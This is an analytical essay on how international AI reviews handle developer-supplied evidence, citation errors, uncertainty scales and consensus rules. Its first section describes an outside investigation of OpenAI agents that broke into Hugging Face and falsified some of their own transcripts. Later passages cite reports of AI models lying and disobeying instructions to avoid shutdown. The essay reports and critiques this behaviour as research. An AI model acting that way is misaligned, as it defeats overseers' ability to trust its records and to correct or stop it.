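OpenAI gave the investigators more access as they complained about its limits. It first planned a two-day visit and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later invited them back twice, for six days in all, and added a broader set of 1,196 overlapping transcripts. On the third visit, they discovered that what they had thought was the name of a project phase was an agent's name. Their report could have contained that mistake if they had published it after the first visit.

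They also tested whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of it because many had parts missing.

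A sample of 100 messages can detect a large gap but may miss a small one. If 3% of the messages came from agents whose transcripts OpenAI had left out, a random sample would have a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of containing none of them. If only 1% did, the chance would be about 37%. The method also can't find agents that never wrote on the board, and it relies on OpenAI's copy of the board. Even so, it is much better than trusting a developer's claim that the data are complete, and other inspectors should copy it.

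Some of the records were unreliable. Agents had falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. The investigators found no large-scale falsification but could not rule out that they had missed some. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack. They warn that its work was often unreliable and hard to check. There is no sign that the model protected other agents, but a review should prefer analysis by an unrelated model when one is available.

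The most serious limit was that they could not run the internal model that had done most of the work. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. That is sensible security, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could change the instructions and test whether the agents behaved differently.

METR's requirements for a full investigation include running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. In this case, the investigators had nearly complete transcripts and spoke with staff, but they did not have the main model, and the origins of the behaviour in training were outside their scope. A review can therefore use their report as good evidence of what these agents did, but as much weaker evidence of what caused it or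 how often it might happen again.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the joint report. The investigators' private version had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The report opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. This is useful because readers who can't see what is missing at least have the investigators' word on whether it matters.

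METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth around $400,000. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this concern affected some of their decisions on drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Their candour makes the report more credible, though any investigator who needs a company's permission to come back will face the same pressure.

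The accounts are also less independent than they seem. OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its own report, and the investigators used OpenAI's data, so agreement between the two does not count as two separate confirmations. The best-supported facts are those that Hugging Face's records also confirm. For example, OpenAI dates the last meaningful attack to 13 July, Hugging Face reports cutting off the agents that day, and the transcripts are consistent with both.

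### Excluding or labelling the evidence

The simplest way to handle evidence that outsiders can't check is to leave it out, as IARC does with unpublished studies. Any reader with a good library can then examine everything the reviewers relied on, and a company can't sway the result with a study its critics never see.

A review that refuses all evidence from developers risks leaving out something important that only the company knows. Such a review would have had to describe the Hugging Face attack as the work of an unidentified AI system. IARC's rule is milder, because it excludes unpublished studies but doesn't exclude a study because a company did it. Under that rule, OpenAI's report could qualify as a public document, although the transcripts behind it could not. But a company could then keep a bad result out of the review by not publishing it.

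Labelling sources takes very little time or effort. The *International AI Safety Report* already marks industry-affiliated sources with an asterisk. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does better in one footnote, where it attributes the figure of nearly one billion weekly ChatGPT users to OpenAI and adds that no company publishes comparable figures across platforms, which makes the number hard to verify.

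Readers don't know what to do with a bare label. They may ignore it, or dismiss an honest test because a company paid for it. The label would be more useful if it showed who designed the test, who ran it and whether anyone outside the company had access to the same model. For the company with ten settings, reviewers could write that the developer reported no dangerous ability in eight settings and did not publish the other two. This would prevent most of the damage, but only if the reviewers know there were ten settings.

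### Waiting for independent replication

A stricter review could admit a developer's result only after someone else had reproduced it. That would catch honest mistakes as well as selective reporting. The joint tests by the network of national AI institutes are a small working example. If the institutes get different results, they learn that the result depends on how they ran the test.

Replication, like peer review, is slow and can leave reviewers with an outdated figure. It is also expensive. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that realistic test environments cost more to build than a quiz and that few organisations have invested enough in them. A replication that uses the same faulty benchmark may also reproduce the fault.

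Some evidence can't be replicated. The main model in the Hugging Face attack is inaccessible, and nobody should repeat a break-in at a real company to check the result. For a single event, reviewers can look for a separate record, such as the victim's logs. Reviewers could reasonably insist on replication before they report a developer's claim that a model is safe, because a mistake could lead governments to relax too early. They should be more willing to publish a warning that hasn't been replicated, if they clearly label it as such, because waiting could leave governments unprepared.

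### Letting a few reviewers inspect it

Some evidence should never be public. If a test shows in detail how a model can help someone make a pathogen, publishing the transcripts could spread that knowledge. A few trusted reviewers could instead examine the transcripts on the developer's premises and report whether they support the developer's conclusion. Government regulators have long reviewed trade secrets this way, and the METR and Redwood investigation is a recent example in AI.

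*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends a more general version that combines independent evaluation with "transparent and tiered disclosure". Under tiered disclosure, the public might get the main result and a description of the method, accredited researchers the test data, and a few cleared reviewers the transcripts and the model itself.

The drawback is that everyone else has to trust the people in the innermost tier. If the company chooses them, decides what they may see and can edit their report, readers have good reason to be wary of it even if nothing improper happens. The METR and Redwood report deals with this better than most because it lists the scope, data, payments and redaction terms. But the extension from two days to six depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and another company might have refused.

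The law now requires developers to disclose some of this information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They may redact these public documents to protect trade secrets or security, and they must report critical safety incidents to a state office. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

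These laws give governments more information than they give the public, but they do not make it easy to compare. Jackson and colleagues point out that the EU and Californian rules leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined. Two companies could both comply and still produce results that no reviewer can compare. Officials may also be unable to share confidential filings with an international body. A review could still ask them whether a company's published summary matches its filing, which would reveal no secrets if the answer was yes.

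Companies have also made voluntary promises. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match that commitment. Such evaluators could follow a model from training to release, which would have been valuable here because the agents' behaviour began in May. But they would work alongside the people they assess and might come to share their assumptions. How useful they are to an international review will depend on whether they may publish findings that the company dislikes.

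The UN Panel would have particular trouble with confidential evidence because its members come from many countries, and a company or its government might agree to show a dangerous result to some members but not others. Those who had seen the evidence could then only ask their colleagues to take a conclusion on trust. A safer approach would be for the Panel to choose two or three outside reviewers whom the company accepts. Each reviewer would work separately and give a short written answer on whether the evidence supports a specific claim.

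The reviewers should also be free to publish a list of what they asked for and did not get. METR's readers know that the investigators could not run the main model and can allow for that. Without such a list, a company that refused nearly every request could still advertise that independent experts had inspected its evidence.

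## Weighing, tracing and correcting the sources

Once writers have admitted a source, they have to tell readers how strongly it supports a finding. A minister who reads that AI "may" help people make biological weapons cannot tell whether the writers mean a 5% or a 60% chance, or whether they relied on one study or fifty. The source also has to contain what the sentence citing it claims, and someone has to correct that sentence if the source turns out to be wrong.

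### The IPCC's scales

The IPCC has the best-known system for expressing uncertainty. Under its 2010 guidance, authors judge the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. Together these judgements give a level of confidence, from very low to very high. For example, many good studies with the same result justify very high confidence.

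Likelihood is a separate scale, for the probability of an outcome:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors should use the most precise term they can defend, and they need a basis for the number, such as statistics, model runs or a formal survey of experts. Confidence and likelihood can also differ sharply. For example, we can have very high confidence that a fair die is unlikely to land on six, because the probability is known to be 17%.

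A finding rated on a scale of likelihood or confidence can still be false or poorly supported. The false claim about Himalayan glaciers came with a very high likelihood, and in 2010 the InterAcademy Council's committee found that some IPCC authors had given high confidence to vague statements with little evidence. But a stated level gives critics something definite to challenge, and authors have to agree on what they mean by "likely" before they publish it.

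### The wording in the AI reports

Neither AI review defines its terms in this way. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses ordinary words such as "may", "could" and "reportedly", and the same word can express very different degrees of support. For example, the Panel uses "may" about workloads that researchers have measured, when it writes that AI-assisted screening of research papers "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" in some settings. It also uses "may" about a catastrophe whose probability nobody has measured, when it writes that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

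The *International AI Safety Report* has the same difficulty. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably" complete some half-hour coding tasks, and a reader would want to know whether that means 80% of the time or 99%.

The Panel does better on economics. It gives a conservative estimate that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, an intermediate estimate of 5–7% higher output over the same period, and the median from a large survey of experts. It adds that the experts disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less about how fast AI would advance. Readers learn how far the experts disagree and why, which is more useful than a label of "low agreement".

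The Panel also lists seven areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including labour markets and the misuse of biology. The list does not show whether the Panel is fairly sure or almost certain about everything else.

In its September brief on the Hugging Face breach, the Panel separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. According to the United Nations release, the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This is a careful way to write about a risk with little data. However, the same release says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a very broad conclusion to draw from one incident without stating a level of confidence.

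AI reviews rarely give probabilities, and they have good reason not to. Jackson and colleagues found that most work on catastrophic AI risk is qualitative and expresses uncertainty through narrative or several scenarios. Nuclear engineers can break a reactor accident down into failures of pumps and valves, estimate the probability of each and combine them. American regulators published the first large study of this kind in 1975. The method assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose AI system.

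This is a reason to avoid the likelihood scale for most AI risks, but a review can still rate evidence and agreement. For those ratings, the writers need only count, read and compare the studies, which they have to do anyway.

### A trial of AI help for novices in biology

A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, which matters for judging who could make a pathogen. The 153 participants either had access to AI models from mid-2025 or worked without AI. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without AI.

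These percentages represent four people out of 77 with AI and five out of 76 without it. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by more than three quarters or almost tripling it.

The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect on completion. By the usual approximation, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of finding a significant increase only if AI raises the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%. If AI had doubled the rate to 13%, the trial would probably not have found a significant increase.

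A review could cite the trial with some confidence against a claim that mid-2025 chatbots enabled most novices to do this work. Nearly 95% of the people with AI did not finish, and the data make a true completion rate much above 13% implausible for similar novices under the same conditions.

The review cannot cite the trial as proof that AI gives no help. AI may have helped participants get further through the sequence without finishing it, which a final completion rate does not capture. The trial also does not show how much AI helps trained biologists, or a determined group with more time and money. Above all, the trial used old models, and no published randomised trial appears to have tested novices in a laboratory with models from 2026.

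In the IPCC's terms, the evidence on whether AI helps novices complete such work is limited, because there is only one randomised trial. Agreement is probably low, since the trial found no measurable benefit and the Panel writes that studies show AI lowering the expertise needed for bioengineered agents. A fair summary for a review might be: "In one randomised trial, AI models from mid-2025 did not measurably increase the share of novices who completed a core laboratory sequence (limited evidence, low agreement). There is low confidence that this applies to newer models." The writers should not conclude from this low confidence that newer models are safe, or that they are dangerous. They should also not add a likelihood, because a laboratory completion rate does not measure the probability of an attack.

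The Panel's sentence on the subject begins "Studies show" but has no reference. The report doesn't cite the trial either, although the trial had been public for more than four months when the report came out. The Panel's conclusion that the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood" fits the trial well. But readers can't check the first half of the sentence, which would worry a government.

### The Panel's 386 references

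Sorting the report's references by title and place of publication gives the following breakdown:

| Kind of source | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed or other scholarly work | 166 | 43% |
| Official documents from governments and international bodies | 76 | 20% |
| Preprints and working papers | 54 | 14% |
| Research institutes and NGOs | 49 | 13% |
| AI developers and other companies | 24 | 6% |
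| Press | 9 | 2% |
| Consultancies and commercial research | 4 | 1% |
| *International AI Safety Report* and its updates | 3 | 1% |
| Trade book | 1 | Under 1% |

Some entries could go in another row. A preprint by a company's staff, for example, may count here as a preprint rather than as a developer's source, so the developers' share is probably a little too low. In the IPCC's 2001 assessment, peer-reviewed articles made up 59% of the sources in the impacts volume and 36% in the mitigation volume, and the scholarly share here falls between the two. The mix is not alarming for a report that covers law, schools and farming as well as computer science.

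The averages hide large differences between subjects, however. The box on Anthropic's Mythos model cites only the Anthropic and Mozilla posts and an update to the Safety Report. In the health chapter, the Panel writes that an AI assistant reached 93% diagnostic accuracy and beat a "comparable foreign solution". The reference is a trade-press article about a product of the Russian company Sber, so it counts as press in the table. The Panel does not name the company or say who ran the tests.

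At least 44 of the 386 entries repeat a work already on the list, which leaves at most 342 different sources. Such repeats can mislead readers. On page 12, the Panel writes that one in four chatbot conversations "reportedly" relate to health, and cites entry 9. On page 31, it repeats the figure without "reportedly" and cites entry 183. Both entries are the same paper, about the use of a single chatbot, but the second entry number makes it look as if new evidence justified dropping "reportedly".

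The same paper on machine translation in healthcare appears three times, as entries 74, 341 and 350. The Panel cites two of these entries in one short box, one for dangerous mistranslations into Tigrinya and the other for translation errors that can affect diagnosis. Entries 345 and 346 have the opposite fault, since they are two different works listed with the same web address.

Some reference numbers lead to sources that have little to do with the claim:

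- For the difficulty of telling authentic media from generated media, the Panel cites entry 120, a paper on how AI models memorise computer code.
- For a point about which national capacities matter in AI governance, it cites entry 291, the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950.
- It cites the American Psychiatric Association for approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and an FDA document for how many psychologists use AI assistants. Somebody may have swapped the two numbers.
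- For the ability of AI agents to infiltrate online communities and fabricate consensus, it cites a 2019 article on deepfakes and a study of politicians who dismiss real evidence as fake. Entry 253, a paper on malicious swarms of AI agents, would fit much better.

These faults look clerical, and correcting the numbers probably wouldn't change most of the findings. But a reader who follows a wrong number to check a claim won't find the evidence for it.

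These observations all concern the July 2026 text, in a copy hosted by the Italian site Agenda Digitale. The UN's web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* links to the full text in English and French. There is no notice of corrections beside the links, so it is hard to tell from that page whether the UN has corrected the list since July.

### Four claims traced to their sources

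The Panel's executive summary credits "one study" with the finding that task length doubles every four to seven months, but gives no reference. The reference list contains three items by METR that might be the study. A later chart shows METR's time horizons doubling every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months since then. Its source is an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

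"Four to seven months" therefore seems to combine an older, slower rate with a newer, faster one. Most readers will take it as the uncertainty around a single rate and may settle on the middle, a doubling time of five and a half months. Task length would then grow 4.5-fold in a year, compared with 6.1-fold at the 4.6 months the chart gives for the recent period. The claim has support, but the summary would be clearer if it gave both rates with their dates.

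The second claim appears in the body of the report, where the Panel mentions AI models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down" and cites a 2024 survey of AI deception in the journal *Patterns*. A survey describes other people's experiments, so a reader still has to find the original. One of this survey's examples is a simulation in which digital organisms "played dead" to get past a test meant to remove fast-replicating ones, which is very different from a chatbot lying to its operator.

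A survey from 2024 also cannot support a claim about how models behave in 2026, or the claim that deception is "increasingly observed in practice". The executive summary makes a different claim, that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions in order to avoid shutdown. A model can disobey an instruction without deceiving anyone. Researchers may well have shown both behaviors, but the Panel should cite the experiment for each, with the model and the instructions it received.

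The third claim is that AI developers are "reportedly" using AI to generate 75% of their new code. The source is a blog post by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, for a Google Cloud event in April 2026. At most, it supports a claim about Google, which sells the tools in question. "Google reports that AI generates 75% of its new code" would be accurate and just as short.

The Panel cites Epoch's benchmark page for the rise on FrontierMath from 19% to 88%. Epoch runs the benchmark, so it is the right organisation to cite. The Panel's chart shows that the scores cover only the three easier tiers of problems, but the text omits this. Epoch also updates the page, so a reader who opens it later may find different numbers and have no way to see what the Panel saw.

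Two other figures conflict with the report's own contents. The executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In a later chapter, the figure is roughly 60% of employment in the United States alone, and the comparison year is 1940, which is also the starting year in the cited study's title. The Panel also describes the rise in Firefox security fixes, from 20–30 a month to 423, as a 1,000% surge, but the correct increase is between about 1,300% and 2,000%. This mistake was probably innocent, since it understates the Panel's own point, but simple arithmetic would have caught it.

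The Panel's critics also make such slips. Tucker and colleagues put "no member endorses every point" in quotation marks, but the actual disclaimer is that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", so some members may have agreed with everything.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The Panel lists the 2026 Safety Report twice, as entries 10 and 21, and one of the report's updates as entry 229. It relies on entry 21 for some of its main judgements, including the evidence dilemma and the views that safety assurance depends on developers' goodwill and that current governance instruments are fragmented and insufficient.

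The Panel took these conclusions at least partly from the Safety Report, and the two reviews share Bengio and several other experts. A government official could easily write that "both international reviews" had reached these conclusions, which would make them seem independently confirmed.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that a competent review is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. After one review makes it, the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. If a second review reaches the same conclusion independently, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second review only repeats the first, the probability should stay at 75%.

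The two AI reviews fall between these cases. Most of the Panel's 40 members had no part in the Safety Report and could have rejected its judgements, so their acceptance is some evidence that the judgements are sound. It is stronger evidence if they read the underlying studies, but the reference list does not show whether they did.

Reviewers can avoid most double counting by tracing each claim back to the original measurement and counting that once. METR's work on time horizons appears in the Panel's list as a post, a conference paper and a web page, and again in the chart adapted from Epoch, but all four present one organisation's measurements. A single paper from a second research group that used its own tasks and human timings would provide real confirmation.

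### Measurements that changed after publication

A review that printed 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 should replace it with METR's value after the March 2026 correction and date the change. If the largest cut, 20%, applied to this model, the new value would be 256 minutes.

The finding that time horizons are growing quickly would still hold. With a doubling time of 4.6 months, a 20% cut sets the trend back by only about a month and a half. But a correction that lowers recent values more than old ones would also make the doubling time longer. In January, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and a review that cited this figure should look for a recalculated one.

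The Panel's chart has a similar problem. Epoch's analysis appears to use data only up to December 2025, before METR's correction, which the Panel's caption does not mention.

METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to correct because there is no new number to substitute. In June 2026 METR published three incompatible values for this OpenAI model and warned that they were not robust. A review that had cited one of them should withdraw it as a measurement and explain that METR has no reliable estimate for this model. It could print all three, with the conditions behind each. It should not average them, because METR never measured the average, and it should certainly not keep whichever value best fits the trend.

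SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software problems in which a model has to change a program's code so that it passes a set of tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models struggled with them, so a review should not apply the 59.4% fault rate to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. Flawed tests lower a model's score, while problems it saw in training raise it. Reviewers can't correct old scores by a fixed amount, because nobody knows how large each effect was for each model.

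A review that used SWE-bench Verified to compare frontier models should therefore withdraw the comparison, or at least stop drawing conclusions from small differences. OpenAI's models compete on this benchmark, so a second opinion is valuable, and Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. Reviewers should also check whether any composite index they cite includes a discredited benchmark.

On 12 June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier, which began with 50 problems, now has 43. Scores from the old and new versions are not comparable, even for the same model. A review that had charted rising scores should either redraw the line with every model tested on the corrected version, or break the line at June 2026 and explain why.

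The Panel published its figures of 19% and 88% less than three weeks after the repair. Its chart ends in the spring, which suggests that both scores come from the old version. Yet if every error had made the official answer wrong, even perfect answers would have scored only about 58% on the old problems. Either most of the errors did not affect the marking, or the 88% comes from the new version and the 19% from the old one, which would make the comparison invalid. Epoch could easily confirm which version each score comes from, and the Panel should ask before it reuses the figures in 2027.

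### Procedures for correcting a report

Anyone can report a suspected error to the IPCC. The working group responsible for the volume examines it, usually with the authors, and the IPCC publishes an erratum if they confirm the error.

The Panel's misdirected references and the 1,000% figure for Firefox would qualify for an erratum, because the authors could have avoided them. METR's March revision would not count as an error in the Safety Report, which had come out in February. The IPCC leaves such changes to its next assessment, which is tolerable in a field where a single revision rarely cuts an important measurement by a fifth. An AI review needs a separate list of sources that changed after publication. METR's entry would need only the old value, the new value and a sentence on whether the finding still holds.

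Neither AI review appears to have published a procedure for reporting errors. The Safety Report's Key Updates were meant to add new evidence. An online archive holds two versions of the first interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024), dated November 2024 and April 2025. The version history doesn't include a reason for the replacement. The changes may have been trivial, but a reader who had quoted the older text would have to compare the two line by line to find out.

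Because the Panel updates its report through the year and released its September brief unedited, several versions of the same finding will circulate. Each version needs a number, a date and a list of changes. The executive summary, which the UN publishes in six languages, has the wrong starting year for new jobs, so all six files need correcting unless the translators noticed the error.

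## Reaching agreement: the procedures and what each filters out

After weighing their sources, the writers have to agree on what to publish. Consensus usually means that nobody sustains an objection. This is a weaker standard than unanimous support, since a member who hasn't read a chapter can join the consensus on it by staying quiet. An objector's power depends on what happens if they refuse to give way.

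### How each body settles a disagreement

Under the principles that the UK government published in 2024 for the *International AI Safety Report*, the Chair and the secretariat first try to bring the Expert Advisory Panel to a consensus on the content. If the panel's meetings don't produce one, the Chair decides. The nominees then receive a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees may have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix, as Ireland's representative did in 2024.

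Under this procedure, no nominee can block anything. A nominee who thinks the programming tasks in our preprint were too tidy can argue against including it and, if they lose, publish a note explaining their objection. The preprint stays in, and readers see both views. But under the principles, only members of the advisory panel can publish a note. A chapter writer who loses the same argument cannot, which is odd, because the writer probably knows the evidence better than most nominees do.

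The UN General Assembly set no rule on voting or consensus for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In the disclaimer to its preliminary report, the panel claims "a broad consensus among its members" and describes their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". The disclaimer doesn't specify how many of the 40 members must agree for a consensus to be broad; 39 would surely be enough, and perhaps 30 would be too.

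Tucker and colleagues asked the Panel to publish this threshold and its way of handling minority positions, because they thought the July report had smoothed over the members' disagreements. After the Panel's first thematic brief, three of them still objected to the Panel's "structural opacity" in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). They also argue that the brief treats the Hugging Face breach mainly as a failure of alignment, in which the agents pursued goals their developers had not intended, when it should have focused on failures of corporate oversight.

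The United Nations release on the brief presents overlooked cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson, and training methods that lead agents to adopt their own goals as the graver concern. Some of the forty experts may reasonably have disagreed with that ranking, but without a dissent note, readers can't tell whether any did.

Governments have no vote on the Panel's text, but they can negotiate elsewhere. Under resolution 79/325, the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue will hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The General Assembly may also reconsider the Panel's terms of reference during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. That possibility gives Panel members some reason to avoid annoying governments, but it gives governments much less influence than the power to hold up a sentence would.

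At the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The authors are present, and the approved wording has to remain consistent with their chapters. If governments can't reach consensus, the IPCC's principles allow them to have their differing views recorded, so no government has a formal veto. But a delegation can delay a sentence for as long as the meeting keeps looking for consensus. It can't remove a study from the underlying chapter. The approved lines include confidence levels, so governments have to agree on the stated confidence in a finding as well as its wording.

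The IPCC's scientists reach agreement among themselves through repeated discussion, without voting, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025). If they can't agree, they may describe alternative interpretations or express the uncertainty on the IPCC's scales. Bommasani wants the AI research conference NeurIPS to take on similar work. He thinks the *International AI Safety Report* should continue to synthesise evidence, including by identifying existing consensus, but should not try to create consensus. The two tasks put different pressures on a minority, because someone synthesising evidence can report that experts are split, while someone trying to form a consensus has to persuade people to change their minds or at least stop objecting.

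Morse and colleagues, in their proposal from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, tried to give governments influence without letting one of them stop the report. Their design has these steps:

1. Working groups of 15 to 20 experts report by consensus and represent every credible position.
2. An expert committee combines their work into an annual report, also by consensus and with all credible positions included.
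3. A council of 40 member states reviews the text. Any state may add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording takes a two-thirds majority.
4. The council approves the report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two thirds.

They compare the footnotes to treaty reservations, which let a country join a treaty while objecting to particular paragraphs. Separate councils for industry and civil society could add footnotes too, but only if all their members agreed.

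Two thirds of 40 is 27 votes, so any 14 states could protect the experts' wording from an amendment. The same 14 could also refuse to approve the report, and the proposal doesn't cover that case. It would be safer to let the experts publish anyway and print the result of the vote on the first page.

| Procedure | What the agreement governs | Who can block | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report (2024 principles) | All content, including wording | Only the Chair | Footnote or appendix for advisory panel members |
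| UN Panel | The report as a whole | Unpublished | No published right to a note |
| IPCC summary | Wording and stated confidence | In practice, a determined government can delay a line | Recorded on request |
| Oxford proposal | Wording and final approval | 14 of 40 states | Footnote for any state |

Neither AI review formally requires consensus to admit a source. The UK government's principles include nothing about agreement on individual sources, and Bommasani describes the choice as a matter for the report's expert authors. The UN Panel has no published rule requiring consensus. It could still become an informal requirement if writers left out a paper because they expected a colleague to oppose it.

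The UN Panel could settle its own rules quickly. *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025) lets the European Union's scientific panel on AI adopt its rules by simple majority. Those rules must cover voting, including a "silence procedure", under which a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

A hypothetical panel admits a source only if all n members accept it. If each member independently accepts a sound source with probability p and an unsound one with probability q, the panel admits a sound source with probability pⁿ and an unsound one with probability qⁿ.

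If each of a panel's 40 members independently accepts a sound source with probability 0.95, all 40 accept it with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Of the 342 or so different sources in the UN Panel's preliminary report, about 44 would pass such a vote even if all of them were sound. For 90% of sound sources to pass, each member would have to accept them 99.7% of the time.

Under a two-thirds rule, a source needs 27 of the 40 votes. Its chance of passing is the probability that 27 or more members accept it, which comes from the binomial distribution:

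| Chance that each member accepts the source | Passes under unanimity | Passes under two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 1.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | Under 0.001% | 70% |
| 60% | Under 0.001% | 21% |
| 50% | Under 0.001% | 2% |

If the first two rows are sound sources and the others are unsound ones that look convincing, unanimity keeps out nearly all sources of either kind. The two-thirds rule works very well as long as most members can recognise an unsound source, but it fails when a polished one convinces 70% of them.

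Real members don't judge independently, because they trained in the same fields, read the same commentary and talk to one another. On a technical paper, most of them will follow the two or three colleagues who know the subject. Suppose the 40 members form five blocs of eight, and everyone in a bloc always votes the same way. Unanimity now admits 77% of sound sources (0.95⁵) and 3% of the unsound sources that each bloc has a 50% chance of accepting. The two-thirds rule, which needs four of the five blocs, admits 98% of the sound sources and 19% of the unsound ones. Shared judgement therefore makes unanimity reject far fewer sound sources, but it also makes both rules admit more unsound ones, because the 40 votes reflect only five independent judgements.

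The pass rates change again when silence counts as agreement, because objecting takes effort and most members never open most references. If each member has one chance in 1,000 of objecting to a sound source, 96% of sound sources pass. An unsound source that each member has a 2% chance of challenging passes 45% of the time. Consensus by silence can therefore be very lenient towards obscure unsound sources, while one determined opponent can still keep out a well-known sound one.

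### Vetoes that aim at a result

The calculation so far assumes that objections are honest mistakes. A participant who objects to sources because of their conclusions can do more damage with fewer vetoes.

In another invented example, ten equally good studies estimate a risk on some scale, one at each whole number from 1 to 10. Their average is 5.5. One party, perhaps a government with a large AI industry, blocks every estimate above 7, and the average falls to 4.0. A second party, which wants the risk to look serious, responds by blocking the lowest estimate. The average rises to 4.5, and the range shrinks to 2 to 7.

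| Estimates admitted | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5.5 | 1 to 10 |
| Without those above 7 | 4.0 | 1 to 7 |
| Without those above 7 and the lowest | 4.5 | 2 to 7 |

The second veto removes more evidence and makes the experts seem more certain than they are, though it may look like a fair compromise because it moves the average closer to the correct one. If the second party had blocked the three lowest estimates, the average would have returned to exactly 5.5, with a range of only 4 to 7. A government planning for the worst case would then prepare for a 7, even though an equally good study had found a 10.

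If an objector gets high estimates removed, readers can't detect it without a register of rejected sources. Dissent notes avoid this problem because the objector can criticize the estimates in print without removing them. If a participant gets "the risk may be as high as 10" cut only from the summary, readers can still find the study in the chapter.

### Voting when a single "no" is enough

Unanimity can fail even if every member is honest and wants the right answer. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed this for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (*American Political Science Review*, 1998). In their model, jurors vote at the same time without talking, and all must vote guilty to convict. Each has seen a private piece of evidence that is more likely than not to point to the correct verdict.

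Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if everyone else votes guilty, because a single vote to acquit frees the defendant. A juror who realizes this will decide how to vote by assuming that all the others have voted guilty. That suggests most of them saw evidence of guilt, which outweighs the juror's own doubts. Jurors with evidence of innocence therefore sometimes vote guilty. As the jury grows, the chances of convicting an innocent person and of acquitting a guilty one both fall to zero under a majority or two-thirds rule, but under unanimity the chance of convicting an innocent person does not.

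The model carries over to sources if "guilty" becomes "sound" and "convict" becomes "admit". As an illustration, suppose that half of all proposed sources are sound, that each of 40 members judges a source correctly 80% of the time, and that they consider both kinds of error equally bad. The table gives the results if everyone uses the same strategy and nobody can do better by changing it:

| | Unanimity | Two thirds |
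|---|---|---|
| A member with doubts votes to admit anyway | 94% of the time | 25% of the time |
| Sound sources admitted | 63% | 99.9% |
| Unsound sources admitted | 15% | 0.05% |

If members had voted only on their own judgement, unanimity would have admitted almost no sources, sound or unsound. When members think ahead, the panel admits many of the sound sources but loses the strictness that was the reason for choosing unanimity. Adding members wouldn't restore it, because with these numbers the share of unsound sources admitted would settle at about 16% as the panel grew.

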